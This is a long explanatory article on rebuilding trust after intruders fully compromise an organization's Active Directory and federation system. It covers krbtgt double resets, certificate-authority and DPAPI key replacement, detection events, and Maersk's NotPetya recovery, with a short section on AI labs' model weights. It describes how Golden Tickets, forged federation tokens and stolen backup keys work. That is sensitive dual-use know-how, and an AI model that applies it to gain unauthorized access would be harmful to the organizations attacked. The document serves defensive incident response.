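# Rebuilding trust after total compromise of an organization's identity system

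## What an identity system does, and what its total compromise means

An identity system is the directory, sign-in services and keys that an organization uses to establish who a user or machine is and what it may do. In many organizations its centre is Active Directory (AD), Microsoft's directory for an organization's own network, which holds every account and its password data. File servers, mail servers and business applications mostly identify users by querying the identity system or checking a proof that it issued.

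In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn that an intruder who controls AD has privileged access to every system and user that AD manages, and can often extend that access to cloud services. The usual responses to a break-in, such as changing a password or reinstalling a laptop, assume that the organization still controls the system that records the new password, which is no longer true after a compromise of AD. For the most determined intruders, the agencies say, eviction (the coordinated removal of an intruder's access, footholds and usable credentials) can require anything from resetting every user's password to rebuilding AD itself.

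### From a password to a file server

AD divides a network into domains, each with its own accounts. A domain controller is a server that holds a copy of the directory and checks sign-ins against it. Most domains run several, so any of them can handle a request. Domains that trust one another form a forest, the outermost boundary of that trust.

Sign-ins use Kerberos, a protocol that works with tickets, which are encrypted proofs of identity that other systems accept in place of a password. Microsoft's *How the Kerberos Version 5 Authentication Protocol Works* describes the version in Windows Server 2003. Ciphers have changed since then, but the steps still happen in the same order. Suppose an accountant arrives in the morning and wants to open a spreadsheet from a shared folder.

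1. She types her password. Her workstation turns it into a key and encrypts the current time with that key. A domain controller finds the same key in the directory, decrypts the time and so confirms that she knows the password. It sends back a ticket-granting ticket, which holds her name and the groups she belongs to. The controller encrypts this ticket with the key of the krbtgt account, a built-in account that nobody signs in with. Her workstation stores the ticket but cannot read it.
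2. She opens the shared folder. Her workstation sends the ticket-granting ticket to a domain controller and asks for a ticket to the file server. It also encrypts a timestamp with a short-lived session key, to show that it did not merely steal the ticket. The controller decrypts the ticket with the krbtgt key, then issues a service ticket with her name and groups in it and encrypts that with the file server's own key.
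3. Her workstation passes the service ticket to the file server. The server decrypts it, reads her groups, compares them with the folder's permissions and opens the folder.

The domain controller looks up the accountant's password key only once, when she signs in, and relies on the ticket after that. Microsoft says this is for speed, since a fresh lookup for every request would slow the controllers down. As a result, every controller in the domain accepts any ticket that decrypts correctly under the krbtgt key as proof of identity, even if no controller issued it. The list of groups has its own signature, but Microsoft's *2.8.2 KDC Signature* specifies that the controller makes that signature with the krbtgt key too.

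Somebody who steals the krbtgt key can therefore forge tickets on their own computer, choosing the name, groups and lifetime. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call such a forgery a Golden Ticket. The default lifetime is ten hours for a genuine ticket and ten years for one forged with Mimikatz, a popular attack tool.

Some people sign in with a smart card, which proves their identity with a certificate, a signed statement that ties a cryptographic key to a name. The server that signs it is called a certificate authority. A certificate stays valid after its owner changes her password. An intruder who steals the authority's private key can forge certificates for anyone in the domain, and Windows' own backup tools can extract that key if it is stored on an ordinary server.

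### From a company sign-in server to a cloud application

Cloud services have no access to the company's domain controllers, so they need other proof of who a user is. Each customer of a shared cloud service has a tenant, a separate space with its own accounts and settings. The company can set its tenant to accept identities confirmed by its own server, an arrangement called federation. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025) contains the rules for federation published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under NIST's definition, a service called the identity provider signs users in and confirms their identities to other applications, which never check the user's password or device themselves.

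Before anyone can sign in, the application and the identity provider have to recognize each other. The application records an identifier for the provider and, under the rules in NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs*, links it to the public keys it will use to check the provider's signatures. Often the application stores only an address and fetches the current keys from there, as NIST's *Common Federation Requirements* explains. This makes routine key changes easy, but it also lets anyone who can edit that address in the tenant decide whose signatures the application accepts.

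Now the accountant opens a cloud application. It sends her browser to the company's sign-in server, which in many Microsoft networks is Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS). AD FS checks her identity against the directory, writes a token containing her name and how she signed in, and signs it with a private token-signing key. Her browser carries the token to the application, which checks the signature with the matching public key and lets her in.

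NIST lists signing by the identity provider and signature checking by the application as the defence against forged tokens. This defence works only while the provider's private key stays secret. Someone who steals the key can sign a token for any user without knowing any passwords. They can also write into the token that the user passed multi-factor authentication (a second check, such as a code or a hardware key), and a cloud service that trusts such claims will skip its own check. Intruders used this technique in the SolarWinds campaign, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners date to 2019.

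The two sign-ins share a weak point in Active Directory. AD FS encrypts its signing key and stores the master key that decrypts it in Active Directory. An intruder who controls the on-premises directory can therefore get the master key, decrypt the signing key, and forge cloud identities.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that uses a key on request without releasing the key itself. If the certificate authority's key is in an HSM, an intruder cannot export it and keep forging certificates after losing access. During the intrusion, though, an intruder who controls the server in front of the HSM can probably still have it sign certificates, which stay valid until they expire or somebody revokes them.

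### What counts as total compromise

A compromise is total when the intruder controls the directory or holds a key that can forge any identity. Microsoft's *Recovering from systemic identity compromise* uses a slightly broader definition, a foothold in the administration of the identity infrastructure. The narrower definition is more useful for planning a recovery because it distinguishes keys that give access to everything from keys that give access to one machine.

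| Stolen key | What the thief can forge | Where the forgery works |
|---|---|---|
| Key of the krbtgt account | Ticket-granting tickets for any user | Across the domain |
| Certificate authority's private key | Sign-in certificates for any user | Across the domain |
| Token-signing key | Tokens for any user | Every cloud service that accepts the company's identity provider |
| Key of one computer or service account | Service tickets for any user | That computer or service only |

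Stealing the key in the last row is not enough for a total compromise, but the theft is hard to detect because the forger never contacts a domain controller. The token-signing key is a borderline case. If the cloud tenant's administrators sign in through federation, a thief can forge an administrator's token and take over the tenant. Microsoft therefore advises that privileged cloud accounts exist only in the cloud, with no link to the company's own directory.

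### Destroyed, copied or changed

An intruder who controls the directory can destroy it, copy its secrets or quietly change its contents. A remedy for one of these harms does little for the other two.

Destruction is obvious at once because nobody can sign in after malware wipes the domain controllers, as happened at the shipping company Maersk in 2017. The organization must then restore the directory from a surviving copy or build a new one and enrol every person and machine again. Restoring the old keys with the directory is safe if nobody stole them first, but that needs checking because an intruder who can wipe a domain controller can usually copy it too.

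Intruders can copy the directory without disrupting the network. Each domain controller stores it in a database file that contains a password key for every user and computer, the krbtgt key and the keys for trusts with other domains. Intruders can take the file with standard Windows tools or find it in a poorly guarded backup. They can also pose as a domain controller and request the data, since controllers routinely send one another such updates. Where a network still runs NTLM, an older sign-in protocol, an intruder can sign in with a stolen password key without working out the password.

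A backup does not help against copying, because it contains the same secrets. The remedy is re-keying, which means replacing each secret and making everything that relied on the old one stop accepting it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat a copied database as the complete compromise of a domain and call for a coordinated reset of all user and computer passwords. The reset may not be enough, because AD also holds a backup key for the data that Windows encrypts on each user's behalf, such as saved passwords, and nobody can change that key. Microsoft's only supported remedy is to create a new domain and move all users into it. The timing of the reset also matters, because some intruders copy the database repeatedly to get the new passwords.

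Quiet changes to the directory are the hardest damage to repair, because the directory then lists the intruder as legitimate. An intruder with administrative control can create accounts, widen permissions or, as Microsoft describes, attach their own credentials to an application that can already read everyone's mail. New keys do not undo any of this. A domain controller with a new krbtgt key will still issue genuine tickets to an account the intruder added. Password resets can fail too, because AD has an old compatibility setting that stores passwords in recoverable form. An intruder who turns it on for chosen accounts can read each new password after the next reset.

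A backup helps here only if it is older than the change, and the six agencies say that sophisticated intruders may stay inside AD for months or even years. Otherwise the organization has to either examine every account, permission and trust that confers power, or start again with a clean directory. Examining a large directory is slow and uncertain because it holds thousands of objects with complex permissions between them, and the agencies say that intruders sometimes understand a directory better than its owners do. If investigators miss any means of persistence (a way to keep or regain access after discovery), the intruder can use it to get back in.

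An incident can involve more than one of these losses. An organization that notices only the wiped servers may restore a directory whose secrets an attacker has copied, or one that contains an account an attacker planted.

### Why an AI lab is exposed

The most valuable file at an AI lab is often a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A lab may encrypt its weights in storage and keep the keys in a key-management service, which controls which identities may use them.

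When a server has to load the model, it presents a token from the identity system to the key-management service. If the token's signature is valid and that identity may use the key, the service releases the key and the server decrypts the weights. The service does not independently check that the identity system issued the token to the right machine. Encryption therefore protects the weights from someone who steals the disks, but does very little against an intruder who can forge the server's token or add an account to the group that may use the key. An HSM behind the service prevents the master key from being extracted, but it still carries out any request that the service approves.

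A lab's exposure depends on its design. If it runs its key-management service on administrator accounts that the staff directory does not control, an intruder in that directory cannot rewrite the rules on who may use the keys. Microsoft recommends keeping privileged cloud accounts separate for the same reason. The intruder could still forge server identities as long as the servers get their tokens from the compromised system.

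A lab can make a stolen password useless by replacing it, but new encryption keys don't protect weights that someone has already decrypted and copied. An intruder who could write to the storage may also have altered the weights, and the altered model may load and run without any error.

An organization that has lost its identity system therefore has to find out whether its people can work again, whether the intruder is out, and whether the data the system protected is still secret and unaltered. People can answer the first question by trying to sign in. To answer the second, investigators need logs and a search for leftover access, and an intruder with administrative control may have erased some of those logs. Secrecy depends on what the intruder read or copied before anyone noticed, so an organization can have a clean new directory and working staff and still not know whether someone else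 has its most valuable files.

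## Replacing the passwords and keys of an on-premises directory

When an intruder has copied the directory but left it running, the organization can try to keep the directory and replace every secret inside. Having staff change their passwords replaces only a small part of these secrets, because the copied database also holds keys that belong to machines, to services and to the directory itself. Most of these keys still work after staff change their passwords, and each needs its own method of replacement.

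### The krbtgt key

Tickets forged with a stolen krbtgt key go on working after the employees they name have changed their passwords.

To replace the key, an administrator resets the password of the krbtgt account, following the steps in Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery*. Windows ignores the password the administrator types and generates a strong one. The administrator has to repeat the reset some hours later. Domain controllers keep the current and previous krbtgt passwords so that people who signed in just before a reset can carry on working. After a single reset, the stolen key belongs to the previous password, so every controller still accepts it.

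In *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises waiting at least ten hours between the resets, so that the first new password can reach every domain controller. The wait also lets genuine tickets with the default lifetime expire. An organization whose tickets last longer has to wait until after they expire.

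### The double reset on a clock

Suppose an intruder copied the directory on Thursday and so has that day's krbtgt key, key A. The organization resets the krbtgt password on Saturday, when few people are working. A new password takes an hour to reach every domain controller. The first reset creates key B and the second creates key C.

| Saturday | What happens | Keys the updated controllers accept | Tickets forged with key A |
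|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | First reset | B and A | Work |
| 09:00 | The last controller receives key B and stops issuing tickets under key A | B and A | Work |
| 19:00 | The last genuine ticket under key A has expired. Second reset | C and B | Fail at each controller that has key C |
| 20:00 | The last controller receives key C | C and B | Fail everywhere |

Employees who signed in after 09:00 have tickets issued under key B, so the second reset barely affects them. The ten hours run from 09:00 because a controller that has not yet received key B keeps issuing tickets under key A. Microsoft publishes a script that performs one reset and then checks that every writable controller has the new key.

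The intruder may keep a little access after 20:00. Service tickets are encrypted with the key of the server they give access to, and a krbtgt reset does not change that key. If the intruder used a forged ticket at 19:55 to get a service ticket for the file server, that service ticket could last until early Sunday.

If nobody performs the second reset, controllers will accept key A until someone next resets the password. That could be a year later, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise changing it every twelve months.

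A second reset at 08:15 would end the forgeries almost eleven hours sooner, but it would leave everyone who signed in before 08:00 with a ticket that no updated controller can read. Most workstations request a new one, though two Microsoft engineers, Shaikh and Garg, have seen some non-Windows clients fail to do so until the old ticket expires. They also warn that a controller that misses a reset may lose the trust of the others. They think the ten-hour gap limits disruption and may add nothing to security, which seems right because forged tickets work throughout the gap. An organization that believes the intruder is active that morning may reasonably choose the earlier reset despite the disruption.

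The third failure is harder to notice. At 13:00 the intruder uses a forged ticket to reach a domain controller and again copies the directory, which now contains key B. At 19:00 the administrators perform the second reset on schedule. Controllers drop key A but keep key B as the previous password, so the intruder can forge new tickets with it. Removing key B takes a third reset, at 06:00 on Sunday if the administrators again allow an hour for replication and ten for tickets to expire. That reset also fails if the intruder has copied the directory again since 19:00. Both resets have to happen after the intruder can no longer read the directory. Shaikh and Garg write that Microsoft's recovery teams reset the account only after closing every back door.

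### Other krbtgt accounts, side effects and evidence

A domain can have more than one krbtgt account. Each read-only domain controller has its own, and Microsoft's procedure for writable controllers does not reset that account's password. CISA notes that administrators must run the reset script separately for the two types of controller. If a company has linked its domain to Microsoft's cloud sign-in service for Kerberos, an account named krbtgt_AzureAD holds another ticket key, which administrators rotate with a different command.

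Even well-timed resets of the krbtgt password have side effects. Applications that depend on the directory may all request new tickets from the domain controllers at once and overload them. If a single controller fails, administrators can no longer restore it from a backup made before the reset, because its krbtgt password will not match the others. They have to set up a new controller instead. CISA warns that in domains where nobody has ever reset the password, the account may still use outdated ciphers, and the reset can then disrupt replication.

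Forging a ticket-granting ticket leaves a gap in the logs. A genuine sign-in produces event 4768 when the workstation requests a ticket-granting ticket and event 4769 when it requests a service ticket. Forgers make the ticket-granting ticket on their own computers, so only event 4769 appears. Different controllers may handle the two requests, so investigators need logs from all of them to be sure that event 4768 is missing. Careless forgers also leave names of users who do not exist, groups that do not match the directory, or odd lifetimes. Because a careful forger copies genuine tickets closely, the agencies recommend the double reset on suspicion alone.

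### User and service passwords

Changing a user's password makes the old password key useless for signing in. But some accounts don't belong to a person, or their owner is on leave, so there may be nobody to change the password. Service accounts, which run programs such as databases and backup systems, often have wide privileges and may have had the same password for years. A thief with the copied database can sign in as any of these accounts until an administrator resets it.

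Resetting a service account's password can stop the program that uses it, because the old password is often saved in the program's configuration and somebody has to update it there. The new password also has to be long, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise at least 30 characters. Any user in the domain can request a ticket to a service, and the domain controller encrypts that ticket with a key made from the service account's password. An intruder who still has one ordinary account can therefore guess passwords against the ticket offline, without causing any failed sign-ins. This attack usually shows up as a burst of ticket requests for many different services. Other misuse of stolen passwords looks like normal work, apart from sign-ins at odd hours or by accounts that rarely sign in.

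Resetting passwords in the directory does not change the password of the local administrator account on each workstation. Before 2014, many organizations set these passwords through Group Policy, the directory's system for distributing settings. Group Policy encrypted the passwords with a key that became public around 2012 and stored them in files that every user could read. Microsoft's 2014 patch prevented the creation of new files of this kind but did not delete the existing ones. A recovery therefore includes deleting them and giving each machine a new local password.

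Windows can also manage service passwords automatically. For a group managed service account, domain controllers calculate a new password every 30 days by default from a root key in the directory. The passwords are hard to guess, but a copy of the directory exposes the root key. CISA warns in *Rebuild Group Managed Service Accounts (gMSA)* (2025) that anyone who has seen this key once can calculate current and future passwords, so resetting the account may achieve nothing.

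The remedy is a new root key, and how to apply it depends on what the organization knows about the theft. In Microsoft's *How to recover from a Golden gMSA attack*, the company sets out three cases:

- If the organization knows when the theft happened, it can create a new root key and restore the accounts from a backup made before that date. The restored accounts have overdue passwords, so controllers calculate fresh ones from the new key. The restore also brings back the old list of who may retrieve each password, which administrators have to check.
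- If it does not know what the intruder took or when, it has to disable every managed account, create replacements under the new key and move each service to its replacement. Permissions that name the old accounts no longer work, and administrators have to find and rewrite them.
- If a domain administrator has resigned and there is no sign of theft, a new root key is enough, and the passwords can change on their normal schedule.

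Domain controllers need ten hours before they can all use a new root key, so this repair also takes most of a day, and services that depend on disabled accounts stop in the meantime. Administrators delete the old key only after every account has moved to the new one. An organization can log each reading of the root key from the live directory, but not a reading from a copied database. Because the intruder may have used one domain to reach the others, Microsoft suggests repairing every domain in the forest.

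### Computer accounts

Every computer in a domain has its own account and a password that no person ever types. *Machine Account Password Process* (Singh, 2009) explains that a background service on the computer regularly checks the password's age. Once the password is more than 30 days old, the computer chooses a new one and sends it to a domain controller. The directory never initiates the change or rejects a password for being old, so a laptop that has been offline for a year can reconnect with its old password.

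An administrator can force all staff to choose new passwords at their next sign-in, but the directory cannot force a computer to change its own, so computer accounts are easy to miss. Until the computer changes its password, an intruder with the old password key can sign in to the domain as that computer. They can also forge service tickets to it, which lets them read its files or schedule programs to run on it. The intruder may have turned on a Windows setting that stops a computer from changing its password. Singh gives the setting's location, and a recovery team should check it on every machine.

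The coordinated reset after a theft has to cover the password of every computer, including domain controllers, and each change works best when it starts on the computer itself. The computer and the directory each store only the current and previous passwords, and Singh warns that they may be unable to communicate if their passwords are more than two changes apart. Somebody then has to reconnect the computer to the domain by hand. Windows falls back on the previous password when the two sides disagree, so it is prudent to assume that one change leaves the stolen password partly usable and to change it twice.

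Machines that are switched off or away from the network will miss the reset. The directory records when each computer last changed its password, so administrators can list the computers whose passwords predate the reset and disable their accounts. These computers cannot reconnect until somebody examines them.

Forged service tickets bypass the domain controllers, so any evidence is on the target computer, which logs the sign-in (event 4624) and the groups listed in the ticket (event 4627). Investigators can compare those groups with the directory. Many organizations collect sign-in logs only from their domain controllers, so the target's logs may no longer exist by the time they suspect a forgery.

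### The certificate authority's key

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that password changes do not affect certificates and that response teams do not always revoke certificates after an intrusion. A certificate that an intruder obtained in the first week can therefore still work after the clean-up. Microsoft's *Securing PKI*, written for Windows Server 2012 R2 and earlier, bases the response on whether the intruder only obtained certificates, could use the certificate authority's private key, or copied that key.

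In the mildest case, the intruder got certificates through the certificate authority's normal process, for example because a badly configured template let any user request one in somebody else's name. The authority logs the certificates it issues, so administrators can look for those where the requester and the named person differ, revoke them, correct the template and keep the authority's signing key.

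An intruder who copied the certificate authority's private key can make certificates on their own computer, and the authority has no record of them. Administrators cannot revoke certificates they cannot list, so the domain has to stop trusting the authority altogether. SpecterOps' *Certified Pre Owned* describes an Active Directory object called NTAuthCertificates, which lists the authorities whose certificates the directory accepts for sign-in. Removing the compromised authority from the list blocks both its forged and its genuine certificates. An organization that does not use certificates for sign-in can empty the list. Administrators should also look for authorities they do not recognize, because an intruder who controls the directory can add one.

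Even if the key is in an HSM, there may be no complete record of what the intruder signed with it. Microsoft therefore starts by assuming, as it does for a copied key, that every certificate from that authority is suspect. With an HSM, the intruder can forge certificates only while they have access to the server, whereas a copied key is useful for as long as any system trusts the authority. Even so, unknown certificates may take years to expire. Replacing the key is usually safer in both cases.

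Replacing a certificate authority means creating a new key, normally on a rebuilt server, and issuing a new certificate to everything that held an old one. Windows can renew many user and computer certificates automatically. Administrators must individually handle web servers and other systems whose certificates need a typed name or a manager's approval. Microsoft suggests using the authority's database as a starting inventory, but cautions that some organizations configure high-volume certificates to leave no entry in it. If one authority serves several forests, each forest has its own list to correct. SpecterOps recommends rehearsing the replacement of a top-level authority's key on paper, because the replacement is likely to disrupt the business.

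Theft of the certificate authority's private key may leave no trace, because Windows does not audit certificate authorities by default. Even with auditing on, exporting only the certificate and private key does not trigger the database backup event (4876). Another log records such exports, but only if somebody enabled it beforehand. Later misuse is easier to find because domain controllers record ticket requests that rely on a certificate. If the authority has no record of issuing that certificate, it is probably a forgery, unless it is a high-volume type that the authority does not list in its database.

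### The keys to users' saved secrets

Windows uses the Data Protection API (DPAPI) to encrypt secrets that users save on their computers, such as browser passwords, remote-desktop logins and tokens for cloud services. DPAPI encrypts each secret with a master key that belongs to the user, then encrypts the master key with the user's password. Windows also encrypts a second copy of the master key with a backup key that belongs to the whole domain, so that users who forget their passwords do not lose their secrets.

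A thief who has the backup key, the user's master-key file and the encrypted data can read the secrets on their own computer. The master-key file and the data can be taken from the user's machine or a backup of it. Changing the user's password does not help, because it re-encrypts the master key in the user's files but not in the thief's copy. A certificate authority's private key can be exposed in a similar way, which is partly why the security company Mandiant recommends a hardware security module (HSM).

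According to Microsoft's *DPAPI backup keys on Active Directory domain controllers*, domain controllers generate the backup keys only once, when the domain is created. Fuchs (2025) points out in *DPAPI Backup Key Compromised* that restoring the directory from an older backup brings back the same key.

Microsoft supports no way of changing a domain's DPAPI backup keys, but unofficial tools can add a new one and mark it as preferred. SpecterOps' *DPAPI Backup Key Compromise Pt. 1* (2025) explains why this is only a partial repair. The old backup key can still decrypt stored copies of existing master keys, and the intruder may already have decrypted some of them. Adding a new backup key does not change those master keys. Replacing them would mean finding and re-encrypting every secret they protect, but DPAPI keeps no record of what it has encrypted or where.

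The unofficial method also takes time, because each user's profile stores the public half of the old backup key and, according to Fuchs, may keep using it for up to 90 days unless administrators run a script on every machine. Administrators also have to keep the old key, or users lose access to older data. Fuchs, who works for an incident-response company, still recommends the method as a stopgap while the organization plans a new domain. It limits what the thief can read in future, but Microsoft will not support a directory altered in this way.

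The practical remedy for secrets already exposed is to change them at their source. A stolen website password stops working once its owner sets a new one on the website. The organization can also reissue certificates and replace network keys. Without a list of what DPAPI protected, it has to rely on staff to remember what they saved.

Investigators may find evidence that the intruder read the backup key from a live controller if the organization had enabled detailed auditing of directory secrets. If the intruder took the key from a copied database, the only traces are those left by the copying, such as an unexplained snapshot of a controller's disk. The decryption happens on the intruder's computer, so the organization's logs have no record of it.

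| Stolen secret | What the thief can still do after staff change passwords | Replacement | What breaks | Evidence of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| krbtgt key | Forge tickets for anyone in the domain | Two resets, at least ten hours apart | Some non-Windows clients; restoring a single controller from an old backup | Service-ticket requests with no earlier sign-in |
| User and service passwords | Sign in as any account that nobody reset | Reset of every account, with long service passwords | Programs that saved the old password | Unusual sign-in times; bursts of ticket requests |
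| Root key of managed service accounts | Calculate those accounts' passwords, including future ones | New root key, and usually new accounts | Services, until they move to new accounts | Readings of the key, if the organization logs them |
| Computer-account password | Act as that computer and forge tickets to it | Change started by the computer, preferably twice | Machines that fall out of step with the directory | Mismatched groups in the target computer's own log |
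| Certificate authority's key | Forge sign-in certificates for anyone | New key; old authority off the directory's list | Every certificate the authority issued | Sign-ins with certificates it never issued |
| DPAPI backup key | Read saved secrets in any user files they obtain | None that Microsoft supports; a new domain | Everything joined to the old domain | Readings of the key, if the organization logs them |

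### When full recovery needs a new domain

Microsoft recommends moving to a new domain after the theft of a DPAPI backup key, mainly because whoever stole the key probably had administrator rights over the whole domain and may have installed other back doors. SpecterOps argues that the stolen key is reason enough by itself, since it permanently exposes users' secrets.

The two arguments lead to different decisions when an organization is confident that it has found every back door. If access were the only concern, it could reset all the secrets and keep the domain. A stolen backup key rules that out for anyone who wants a complete and supported repair, and it is hard to show that an intruder did not take the key. It is stored in the same database file as the krbtgt key and the password keys, and common attack tools extract it with a single command. In *Critical Confusion*, written for the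 SANS Institute, a security training organization, Brown concedes that nobody has good figures on how often intruders take it. But he advises organizations with valuable data to assume the key was stolen whenever a skilled intruder has reached a domain controller.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are less categorical. They say that after an attacker steals the database file or forges a ticket with the krbtgt key, full recovery "may require" creating a new domain, with new user and computer accounts, and destroying the old one. Their caution is understandable because the move is slow. Brown estimates several days for a simple domain and several weeks or longer for a large one, and SpecterOps accepts that some large organizations will find it infeasible. But the agencies also say that an attacker who copies the database gets the DPAPI backup key, and they cite Microsoft's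 advice as the only supported option in that case. An organization that resets everything else but keeps the domain has to accept that the attacker can still decrypt saved secrets in any user files they obtain.

A new domain has a new backup key, which protects what users save from then on. Files the intruder has already taken stay readable with the old key, so staff have to change the passwords in them.

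## Restoring a surviving copy or building a new directory: Maersk and after

An organization can replace its keys and passwords only if it still has a directory to put the new ones in. On 27 June 2017 the Danish shipping company Maersk lost every copy of its directory that was connected to its network. It recovered with the help of one domain controller in West Africa that happened to be switched off. People rightly cite this recovery as an argument for offline backups, but we also need to understand why Maersk could trust the copy it found, and whether another organization could trust a surviving copy after a different kind of attack.

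### How NotPetya reached every domain controller

The malware, NotPetya, was a worm, a program that spreads between computers on its own. Its makers took over the update server of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies use to file taxes in Ukraine, and sent the worm out as an update. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have blamed the Russian military. Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* journalist who spent about nine months investigating the attack, told the podcast host Rhysider that he knew of only one Maersk computer with M.E.Doc on it, in the company's Odessa office.

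Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), prepared for the US Department of Energy from public accounts, describes how the attack unfolded. The infected update reached a server in Maersk's Ukrainian office on 22 June. On 26 June an administrator signed in to that server, which allowed the worm to collect the administrator's credentials. The attackers triggered the worm the next morning. It spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and took about an hour to encrypt the computers it had reached.

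NotPetya collected the passwords of people who had signed in to an infected computer and tried them on other computers on the network. Where that failed, it used EternalBlue, a tool that exploits a flaw in Windows file sharing. A group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked the tool from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw, but a patched computer would still admit anyone with an administrator's password. After encrypting a disk, the worm displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, but paying would not have recovered the files.

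Maersk had more than a hundred domain controllers, according to Greenberg, and relied on them to back one another up. If one failed, the rest carried on, and a replacement could copy the directory from any of them. This works well against faults that affect one server at a time, but all the controllers ran Windows, were on the same global network, and would accept an administrator's password. A worm that had such a password could wipe them all within the hour.

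Andrew Powell became Maersk's security chief in June 2018, a year after the NotPetya attack. In Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, he says the company had never thought it could lose both its primary and backup directory systems, and that NotPetya's makers designed the malware to destroy online backups.

Some of Maersk's other data survived. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports a 2025 conference talk by Adam Banks, who ordered the network shutdown on the day of the attack. He said the worm did not infect the company's Linux machines, mainframes or storage network, so the company could recover their data from backups. Rhysider says the worm destroyed all the backups, but Banks directed the response and is more specific. Even so, the index that listed the backups was on an infected server, and the Windows applications had no directory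 for identifying users.

Maersk also asked Microsoft whether it could decrypt the disks. Microsoft broke the encryption, but each computer had a different key, and Rhysider reports that finding one key took 22,000 hours of computing. At that rate, finding the keys for 49,000 computers would have taken about a billion hours.

### The controller that was switched off

Administrators telephoned Maersk sites around the world to ask whether anyone had a copy of the directory. They found one controller that had no power when the worm spread. Published accounts differ on where it was and how its contents reached the recovery team.

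| | Greenberg, to Rhysider | Powell, 2019 | Banks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Ghana | Lagos, Nigeria | Lagos, Nigeria |
| Why the controller was off | Power cut | Power cut | Power cut of 48 hours |
| How the data travelled | Staff from Ghana flew to Nigeria and handed it to colleagues from London | Staff removed the machine and flew it out | The company jet collected the drive and the local administrator |
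| Destination | Maidenhead, England | Copenhagen | Not stated |

The surviving controller seems more likely to have been in Lagos than in Ghana, because Banks was in charge at the time and Powell, who joined later, also names Lagos. But Greenberg, who places it in Ghana, interviewed people at the companies that NotPetya hit, and his account includes details that nobody had a reason to invent. He reports that the connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data and that the staff there did not have British visas. He also says the data was handed over in Nigeria, which might explain why someone later confused the two countries. All three men agree that a power cut saved the controller and that someone had to carry its contents by hand.

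Powell says that recovering the directory took nine days. He calls this "isn't good enough" and thinks a company should aim for 24 hours, because it cannot repair anything else until the directory works. Other figures for the recovery range from ten days to three months, mostly because they measure different things:

- Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to BTW Media.
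- Idaho National Laboratory counts 13 days until Maersk had restored its global applications, and several weeks until everything worked. It puts the losses at 49,000 computers and 3,500 of 6,200 servers.
- Banks says that the business was not fully back online for three months.

If the nine days and the ten days both started with the attack, Maersk must have been reinstalling thousands of machines while the directory was still unfinished. In Banks's account of the reinstallation, about 10,000 people from the consulting firm Deloitte and from IBM joined his 2,000 staff. They prepared one clean Windows installation and planned to send it to offices on USB sticks, but no shop had enough sticks. So Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte sent the installation over their own networks to their local offices, where staff copied it onto sticks. Maersk trained its sales and support teams to set up computers so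 that the technical staff could work on the servers.

Banks calls the Lagos drive the "yeast to rebuild the network" and estimates that it saved up to four weeks. Without it, staff would have had to create a new directory for a company of about 120,000 employees from whatever lists of people, machines and permissions survived elsewhere.

Estimates of the cost vary even more. Maersk reported a loss of $250–300 million, mostly from business temporarily lost in July and August. Idaho National Laboratory cites a 2019 figure of $350 million from Maersk's former technology chief, of which recovery accounted for only $30 million. That is hard to reconcile with the figure given in 2025 by Banks, who held that post at the time of the attack. He put the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million before any lost revenue. The company's own figure is the best documented, although it leaves out the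 losses of truckers and cargo owners.

### Why Maersk could use the copy

The Lagos drive was valuable because NotPetya destroyed data and was not designed to hide inside the directory. Apart from being a day or two out of date, the directory on the drive was the one Maersk's administrators had built.

That conclusion depended on a judgement about the attackers, because the date of the copy did not prove it. The infected update arrived on 22 June and, according to Idaho National Laboratory, contained a back door through which the attackers could gather data and run any program. If the power cut lasted 48 hours and was still going on when the worm struck on 27 June, it began no earlier than 25 June. The drive would then have recorded the directory at least three days after outsiders gained a way into Maersk's network.

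Maersk did not know at first whether it was the target. Environmental activists or a rival might have had reason to attack it, so Banks sent analysts to a nearby café to find out. The attackers had sent the same worm to every M.E.Doc customer, so they were unlikely to have added accounts to Maersk's directory beforehand. Maersk reported no data breach. The judgement was reasonable, but a company that was the only victim could not have made it so easily.

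If intruders had instead spent months reading Maersk's mail and then wiped the network to cover their tracks, the drive would still have worked, and staff could have signed in. But the Lagos controller had been receiving updates from the other controllers until its power failed, so it would also have contained any accounts the intruders had added by then, along with the krbtgt key and password keys they had copied.

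Such a drive would still be useful as a record of the company's staff, computers and groups, which somebody could check against payroll and purchasing records while building a new directory. Maersk's rescue saved time mainly because nobody had to do that checking.

### Microsoft's procedure for a whole forest

Maersk had to improvise, but Microsoft publishes a procedure for restoring an entire forest from backup and recommends that organizations rehearse it regularly. Most of the steps keep the restored directory from receiving data from the old one.

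1. **Choose the backups.** Administrators list every domain and pick one writable controller in each that has a trusted backup. They need the administrator password that was valid on the date of the backup, along with a separate password for restoring the directory. Microsoft therefore advises archiving old passwords for as long as the backups remain valid.
2. **Isolate the network.** They shut down every writable controller, then disconnect the machines that they are going to restore from the company's network.
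3. **Restore one controller per domain.** They start with the forest root domain, which holds the groups with power over the whole forest. They check the restored data and try another backup if they find damage.
4. **Remove the others.** They delete the records of all the other writable controllers from the restored directory. The restored controller also takes over any role that only one controller may perform.
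5. **Replace the secrets.** Microsoft calls for two resets of the krbtgt password and of the restored controller's own password. If an attack is suspected, administrators also reset all the administrative accounts before they install any more controllers. They may also need to reset the passwords that link domains and replace managed service accounts.
6. **Reconnect.** They join the restored controllers on an isolated network and check that they exchange updates correctly. Then they connect them to the company's network and make new backups.
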